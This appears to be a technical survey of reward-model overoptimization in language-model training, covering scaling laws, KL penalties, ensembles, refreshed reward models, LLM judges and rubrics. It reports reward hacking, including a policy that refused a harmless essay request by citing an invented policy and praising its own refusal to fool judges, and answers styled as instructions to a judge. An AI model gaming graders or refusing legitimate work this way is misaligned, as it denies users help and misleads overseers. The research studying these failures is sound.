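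Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing law. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

The theory treats post-training as selecting answers from a large pool. Each answer's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. The starting policy picks among suitable answers without regard to reward, while the trained policy can use the comparisons in any way. The proof gives two bounds on the trained policy's gain.

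The first bound comes from the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer is just a normal draw. A standard inequality limits how far the average of any quantity can rise when a distribution moves by a KL divergence of K. Here it gives, for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can find the highest reward among the compared answers that suit the prompt, which number at most 2pM on average. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The same minimization, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

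The smaller of the two limits caps the policy's gain, and a policy can come close to that cap. Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, ranks them, and picks the best answer from a random subset, with the subset's size limited by the KL budget. Its gain grows at the same rate as the upper bound, even when the labels are noisy.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold reward it could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They optimized either by best-of-n sampling or by tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by the exponential formula for the ideal policy. They then checked how much of the variation in these peaks different curves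 could explain (R²):

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation for every proxy size when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of the preferences. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root. It separates √log M from log M less well, and statistical tests did not distinguish them for the smallest proxy.

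If data is the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons, M, doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. At the $1.30 per human comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the cost from $1,300 to $1.3 million for about 40% more gain. Doubling a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would add about 3%. The law also suggests that with ten times as many comparisons, training should go only about 2.3 units of KL divergence further, since the natural log of 10 is about 2.3.

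The weakest part of the theory is its independence assumption, that judging one answer reveals nothing about any other. A real reward model can learn from a few thousand examples that correct code beats broken code and apply this to programs it has never seen. The proof therefore doesn't limit what real reward models can do, and the evidence for the law is mostly experimental. The law held in the experiment even though the gold scores for individual prompts weren't normally distributed. But the experiment tested only selection and reweighting of existing answers, using another model's labels. Nobody has shown that the law holds for human preferences or for a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

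The theory also predicts that the gold reward will plateau instead of falling. Its ideal proxy gives each answer the reward expected given the comparisons, so an answer with no evidence gets the average. Optimizing harder against such a proxy can't lower the expected gold reward. Real reward models can give very high scores to answers for which the data contain almost no evidence, and most remedies try to limit the resulting harm.

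### Larger reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size, while the a for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the reinforcement-learning example above, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79. But under a logarithmic trend, each further drop of the same size in b requires multiplying the reward model's size by a constant factor. The trend also may not carry over to human labels, because the largest proxy, with 3 billion parameters, was half the size of the gold model it imitated, and human judgment has no comparable size.

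### KL penalties and early stopping

When Gao and colleagues added the usual KL penalty, it did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n sampling and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, which makes the best n easy to search for. But their method needs examples with both proxy and true scores, so someone has to supply the kind of trustworthy judgments the reward model was meant to replace.

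A KL penalty can also fail outright. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average score but produces a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the tail is heavy enough, the policy can exploit even larger errors to get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, and its answers may be no better than before.

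If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13. These results are evidence against runaway scores, but weaker evidence against ordinary overoptimization, because errors in practice don't seem to be independent of quality. For example, an answer's length can affect both.

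*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalizing large gradients instead of holding the policy near its starting point. This steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights make little difference. Reward models were more accurate in those regions, and the method beat a KL penalty across a range of experiments. Resetting the KL penalty's reference point to a recent policy, as DeepSeek did, also led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. Distance from the starting point is therefore only a rough guide to where a reward model is inaccurate.

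### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If several reward models are trained separately, they may disagree about exactly those answers that one of them overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
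- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all of them score another answer 2.2. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, 2.6 to 2.2, because of the single score of 5.0. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, and so does ranking by the mean minus half the variance, 2.2 to about 1.9. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula, −β log(average of e^(−score/β)). A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score.

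Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither pessimistic rule for combining the ensemble's rewards showed any overoptimization, while taking their plain mean did. Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance. Without an ensemble, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as strong, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

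Results with human preferences were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models per task at each of several sizes, from five separately pretrained base models. On held-out comparisons, their accuracies differed by only about a point. But when two reward models with different base models scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a base model were more likely to make the same mistakes.

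Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were built on different base models. On summarization with best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by a single reward model of 3 billion parameters beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble built on one base model raised this to 87.3%, and one built on five separately pretrained base models raised it to 90%. Pretraining five models from scratch takes a lot of compute for a gain of under five points, and reinforcement learning could still overoptimize some of these ensembles.

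The ensemble did not prevent errors that all its members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

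Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved more generally that, as more independently trained reward models are averaged, the resulting policy approaches the one that the limit of that average would produce. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. The ensemble recovers the gold reward if that limit is correct, but adding models reproduces any bias in the limit more faithfully.

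Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but that far from the training data their members can agree on wrong scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty separately and subtracts it from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n sampling improved and then declined as n grew, while the version with this penalty kept improving.

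A penalty for uncertainty can also discourage good answers, because it lowers the reward for unfamiliar answers whether they exploit a flaw in the reward model or are better than anything in the training data. Telling the two apart requires new judgments of the answers the policy now writes.

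## Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes

A fixed reward model's average error can grow as training changes the answers that a policy writes. Correcting this error takes new information about those answers, which can come from people, experiments or a checker.

### The error that training cannot see

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, split the policy's average true reward into two parts:

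average true reward = average predicted reward + average bias

An answer's bias is its true reward minus its predicted reward. Training uses only the predictions, so it pushes up the predicted reward whether or not the true reward rises.

Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers are plain, with predicted and true rewards of 1.0, and 10% are padded, with a predicted reward of 1.2 but a true reward of 0.2. The average prediction is 1.02 and the average true reward is 0.92, so the average bias (true minus predicted) is −0.10. If training raises the share of padded answers to 90% and the reward model's score for each answer stays the same, the average prediction rises to 1.18, but the average true reward falls to 0.28 and the average bias becomes −0.90.

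*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training can miss the best policy even with unlimited judgments of the old policy's answers. A reward model of limited capacity fits the most common answers in its data best, and the policy may later write mostly answers that are uncommon in that data.

Reward models can go out of date quickly in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how production chatbots were improved over repeated rounds. When tested on comparisons collected after they were trained, its reward models correctly ranked only about 55–60% of "static" chat pairs and 50–55% of "interactive" ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a new batch of comparisons to the training data consistently raised accuracy on that batch. The low accuracy may not be entirely due to staleness, since answers from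 better models can also be harder to tell apart.

A frozen scorer doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a network that estimates whether an answer will turn out correct, as the only reward. In the healthy runs, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. But when the policy trained on the critic's raw scores, it exploited a remaining length bias, and its early gains later shrank. Converting the scores to pass or fail lowered peak performance somewhat but kept training stable.

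### Telling the current policy's answers apart

Developers usually choose reward models by accuracy, meaning the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set that the model ranks correctly. Those pairs usually come from language models other than the policy. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two answers' scores are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this second omission matters. They studied reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores for the current policy's answers to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

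The team proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. Otherwise, the gradient could grow quickly once training began, and the policy could soon leave the flat region.

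A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a bad one to train with. It could rank every possible answer correctly but give almost identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly could produce faster progress early on if it gives a much higher score to one good answer that the policy has a realistic chance of writing. The scores from a single reward model can also differ clearly across one policy's answers and barely across another's, so no ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

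These theorems cover the plain policy gradient. With GRPO, weak separation can also do harm by magnifying noise in the scores, as described earlier.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

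| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A developer choosing among the five proxies by their accuracy on the dataset would pick the one not trained on the policy's answers. That proxy ranked those answers least accurately and gave them the most similar scores. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this type were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

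Training on the squeezed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not generalize, because the comparison included a scorer built to be accurate but unhelpful.

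Accuracy matters more as training continues. When policies were trained on proxy reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner than when they were trained on it directly, and it could then fall. Among four public reward models tested on several policies, the best one differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the highest gold reward.

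### Predicting the results of 25,600 experiments

Lin and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained, such as a different optimizer or learning-rate schedule. Finding out whether even one proposal works takes a lot of compute, because someone has to train a model with it.

One such run, for a model with 486 million parameters, takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 processor. The modest reinforcement-learning run described earlier would need 25,600 such runs, for a total of 1,152,000 GPU-hours and more than $16 million. This estimate is based on a fairly large run. The team's actual runs averaged about 14 GPU-hours, which would bring the cost closer to $5 million, still far too much for most laboratories.

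The team therefore used a "research world model" to predict the results. This was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, with its weights frozen and a list of real experiments and their outcomes in its prompt. It predicted how much each proposal would improve on a standard training recipe. The reward was this prediction, divided by a task-specific scale and limited to between −6 and 6, with a bonus for unusual ideas and penalties for repeated or unworkable ones. The roughly 25,000 predictions for the main run cost less than $1,000.

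A frozen predictor has the bias problem described above, so the team regularly updated its list of experiments:

1. They ran 100 proposals on the training tasks and put the results in the predictor's prompt.
2. They trained the policy for a stretch of 16 to 32 steps without changing the list.
3. From the current policy's untested proposals, they selected those that the predictor rated highest, spread across different tasks.
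4. A coding agent implemented these proposals, and the team trained a model with each one to measure the real gain.
5. They added the results to the list, whether good or bad, and resumed training the policy.

The main run had 96 steps. The team updated the list after steps 16, 40 and 64, using 31, 38 and 31 new experiments, which brought the total from 100 to 200. They later continued the run to step 128 with 36 more experiments. The predictor needed no retraining because the new evidence went into its prompt.

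To see what the updates achieved, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy with the original 100 records throughout. At several points, they ran both policies' proposals for 60 research situations from tasks kept out of training and compared the real gains with the predicted gains.

| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | 72% | 37% | 61–69% |
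| Cosine similarity of predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Reinforced proposals that were really below average | 18% | 55% | 30–36% |

By the end, the predictor with fixed records did worse than chance. From step 96, the proposals it reinforced had a negative real advantage, −0.31 on average, so training was making below-average proposals more likely. With updated records, the average real advantage of reinforced proposals stayed between 0.18 and 0.59.

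The two policies had diverged by then, so one might have been writing proposals that were harder to judge. To rule this out, the team scored the same proposals with both the original and the updated list of records. At step 96, the predictor ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original list and 61% with the updated one, so the new records account for this difference.

One proposal, to change the number of tokens per optimizer update in NanoChat, a family of small models, shows how the bias grew. The original records had no example of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, when its real reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, its share of the policy's NanoChat proposals rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the first update included seven experiments with this change, five of which made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a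 reward of −1.66, and its share fell to 8%.

### Which answers to check

The choice of experiments mattered as well as their number. The team compared three ways of using 200 real runs, measuring the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte, a unit that reflects how efficiently a model encodes text it hasn't seen.

| Use of the second 100 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The current policy's top-rated proposals | 17.06 |
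| Extra random records, fixed from the start | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

Testing the top-rated proposals catches the errors that training is about to reinforce. Random selection missed the NanoChat change in the first update, and that change's share reached 80% before a later update corrected it. Random selection also tested a change that happened to help a model in the OLMo family on a training task, so the predictor began to favor it. The change eventually made up 53% of the policy's proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it usually did harm. Selecting top-rated proposals corrects overestimates, but a good idea with a low predicted gain may never be tested.

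The new method had a modest advantage over fixed records when both had 200 runs, and much of its average gain came from one model family. The gain was 67.58 on Qwen3 models but −1.89 on NanoChat, where proposals from GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt did better. Across all the conventional language models tested, however, GPT-6-sol with those records averaged only 6.15. Gathering the records cost $60,000, while the new method's experiments, predictions and reinforcement learning cost $56,100 in total.

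### New rounds of human labels

With human judges, the equivalent of Lin and colleagues' loop is to collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its open chatbot, training reward models on a growing set of comparisons gathered each week. According to *West-of-N* (2024), the new comparisons used answers from the latest policy.

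*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts for a 410-million-parameter policy. The retrained reward models became harder to exploit, and the gold reward rose. For most methods, the gains had faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

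Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The pooled set was also larger, so newer data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was most reliable. A policy that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

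With more frequent updates, fewer labels may go to answers the policy no longer writes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several update schedules for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. A periodic version retrained both the policy and the reward model from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and online versions adjusted both after every 64 comparisons. The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version trained on 200,000.

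Besides frequent updates, this method used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two answers to compare. It also added a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevented the collapse that earlier online methods had suffered after improving for a while. The tenfold saving therefore can't be credited to fresh labels alone. The labels came from a larger reward model, which also judged the final results. The team expects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

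Some methods adapt the reward model without new human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO, which sped up training and raised the true reward. *West-of-N* samples many answers from the current policy and treats the ones the existing reward model scores highest and lowest as a new comparison, as if a human had made it. The method picked out better answers from the current policy but reduced the accuracy gains on older human comparisons.

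These methods make better use of the existing judgments, but they add no outside information. If the reward model overrates a new kind of answer and none of the old comparisons are relevant to it, reweighting those comparisons won't reveal the mistake. Labels from the reward model itself may even reinforce the mistake.

### Training the scorer alongside the policy

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label new solutions with very little compute, so the reward model can learn from them at every training step. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems with a reward model that sees both the reference answer and the policy's solution.

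When their rule-based checker accepted a solution, it was right about 96% of the time, but it accepted only 63% of correct solutions, often rejecting the others because of unusual formatting. The team therefore treated the solutions it accepted as correct, but didn't treat the policy's rejected solutions as wrong. At each step, the reward model scored 16 solutions per problem to train the policy. The team then picked one solution that the checker accepted and had a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, retrying until the checker rejected the result. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the reward model to score the original above the altered copy.

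| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.93% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% |
| Checker alone | 57.48% |
| Updated reward model | 58.02% |

The frozen reward model had judged 89.4% of solutions correctly on a benchmark, but around step 120 the policy's training reward jumped to almost 1.0 while its test accuracy collapsed. Continuing to update the reward model prevented the collapse, yet its benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout. Benchmark accuracy therefore barely distinguished the reward model that failed from the one that worked. Even with the updates, the reward model beat the checker by only about half a point.

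*RL Tango* (2025) trained both the policy and its verifier with reinforcement learning. The verifier, also a language model, judged each step of a solution and then gave an overall verdict. It received a reward when that verdict matched the reference answer. The policy received one reward for a correct final answer and another for steps that the verifier approved. Training updated the policy three times for each verifier update. After 200 policy training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO.

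A smaller experiment tested whether the verifier had to keep learning. On an artificial task with 1.5-billion-parameter models, a frozen verifier left the policy with lower accuracy than GRPO with no verifier at all. When the verifier was trained jointly with the policy, it soon learned to reject everything, because most solutions early in training were wrong. The team fixed this by giving the rarer correct solutions more weight. They also reduced the weight of the verifier's step rewards as training went on, partly to limit reward hacking.

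Other systems use correctness labels in similar ways. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) turned graded solutions into judging exercises for the policy, so one model learned both to solve problems and to judge solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 51.8% when trained only to solve problems. *RLAnything* (2026) updates the policy, the reward model and the training tasks together, and adds the reward model's judgment of each step to a reward for the final outcome.

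All four systems get their new information from reference answers or task outcomes, so they don't show how to keep a reward model accurate where nobody can check the result. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also allows a stronger model to label the policy's current answers. It found that success depended on both training the judge on those answers and a large gap in ability between the judge and the policy. That gap narrows as the policy improves, unless the judge improves too.

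*CoVerRL* (2026) goes further and uses no outside labels. It treats the majority answer among the policy's attempts as correct and uses these labels to train the policy to verify answers. The policy became better at verification and learned to filter out some majority answers that were wrong. But the only evidence of correctness comes from the model's own answers, so a mistake that is common and convincing enough can still be labeled correct.

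## Language-model judges and written rubrics as rewards

A reward model's standards come from its training data, so changing them requires new comparisons. A language model prompted to act as a judge takes its standards partly from written instructions, which a developer can edit in minutes. This makes judges attractive for work that no program can check, such as essays, medical advice and research plans. But like a reward model, a judge usually stays fixed while the model it supervises is trained.

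### How a judge produces a reward

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the policy's answer and grading instructions. The judge may write out its reasoning before grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 9 and gave them rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

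Whole numbers make a coarse reward, since a judge may give most of a group's answers the same grade. The judge's token probabilities contain more information. Liu and colleagues therefore used the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each:

expected score = sum over all grades of (grade × its probability)

Suppose a judge gives an answer a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. If the chances for a second answer are 10%, 50% and 40%, its expected score is 7.3. The most likely grade is 7 in both cases, but the second answer gets a higher reward if the reward is the expected score. The extra 0.2 may be noise, which GRPO would magnify if the rest of the group had similar scores.

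A judge can also compare answers. In one version that Liu and colleagues tried, a rollout's reward was the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beat. Comparing every pair in a group of eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them individually takes eight scores, and training with pairwise comparisons took roughly six times as long. Comparing each rollout with a single reference answer takes less compute.

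### From a constitution to a rubric

Anthropic popularized training on AI feedback with Constitutional AI in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles and had a language model use them to choose the better answer in each pair. They trained a reward model for harmlessness on these choices, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested using a language-model judge's scores directly as the reward. This avoids the errors a reward model makes in imitating the judge, but the judge must grade every rollout.

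A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. A rubric can list what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain, an approach that Gunjal and colleagues developed in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A person or a language model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

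Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain. Answer A deals only with the emergency, while answer B covers everything except the instruction to call an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to rest while waiting | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that the condition is getting worse | 1 | Yes | Yes |
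| Explains possible causes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Discusses diet and exercise | 1 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a follow-up appointment | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |

The more dangerous answer gets the higher reward even though the judge made no mistakes. Raising the first weight to 5 would fix this case, but the rubric writer would have to foresee the problem.

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of using a judge. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 conversational prompts, with a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge. In the rubric version, the judge read a rubric written for the prompt and gave a single grade from 1 to 10, instead of adding up scores for separate criteria. The table shows average scores on benchmarks for chat, instruction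 following and creative writing.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10, using a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Rubrics improved on plain grading by about four points and did as well as comparisons with a reference answer written by GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o also graded all the benchmarks. If a policy learns to write answers that one language model overrates, another may overrate them too.

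### Judges that reason

Reasoning models outperform other models at mathematics and on tests for judges. Liu and colleagues examined whether these models also make better judges during training. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they used a single model as the gold standard, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 examples of its scores for varied answers.

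The judges that didn't reason, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (difference from the gold score)² / 81

or −1 for an invalid output. A judge that was three points off therefore earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

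The team then used the judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. A reasoning judge needed four machines with eight A100 processors each, as much hardware as training the policy itself. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used around 3,840 GPU-hours.

Most policies trained by a judge that didn't reason eventually earned that judge's maximum score of 9. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

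In training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual standard of such experiments, overoptimization had disappeared.

A Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

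The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such manipulation, because the team had seen similar answers in preliminary runs. Rewriting the instructions to target this exact pattern didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching OpenAI's o3. This second policy added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies built on Qwen models didn't do as well, so the result depends on the starting model.

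These results also show that a judge's test score was a poor predictor of its value in training. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, using a statistic that is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
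| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement also failed, even though it used rubrics written by the gold judge, so detailed criteria from a stronger model weren't enough to prevent exploitation. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning were easier to exploit than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the best results under the gold judge.

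The 8-billion-parameter judges in the third and fifth rows differ in whether they were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained with judges that imitated it could also fool the gold judge, while policies trained with the other judges mostly fooled only their own. The imitating judges had probably learned the gold judge's errors along with its standards. If so, the gold judge is a weak test of policies trained with those judges, and a high score from an unrelated model such as GPT-4.1 isn't conclusive either. Newer judges may recognize this particular trick, but a policy trained against them will have many more attempts to find another.

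### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges graded answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer. Some judges accepted replies that contained no mathematics, such as stray punctuation, a bare claim to be correct, or text written to look like instructions to the judge.

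Reinforcement learning can strengthen such a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities to get what they call the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × chance that the policy produces the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly rewarded by the judge 30% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time receives about 2.3. The first pattern should become common sooner, even though the judge is three times as likely to wrongly reward an answer with the second.

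The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 sampled answers), so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with examples of 14 patterns at different rates. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded their predictions before reinforcement learning began.

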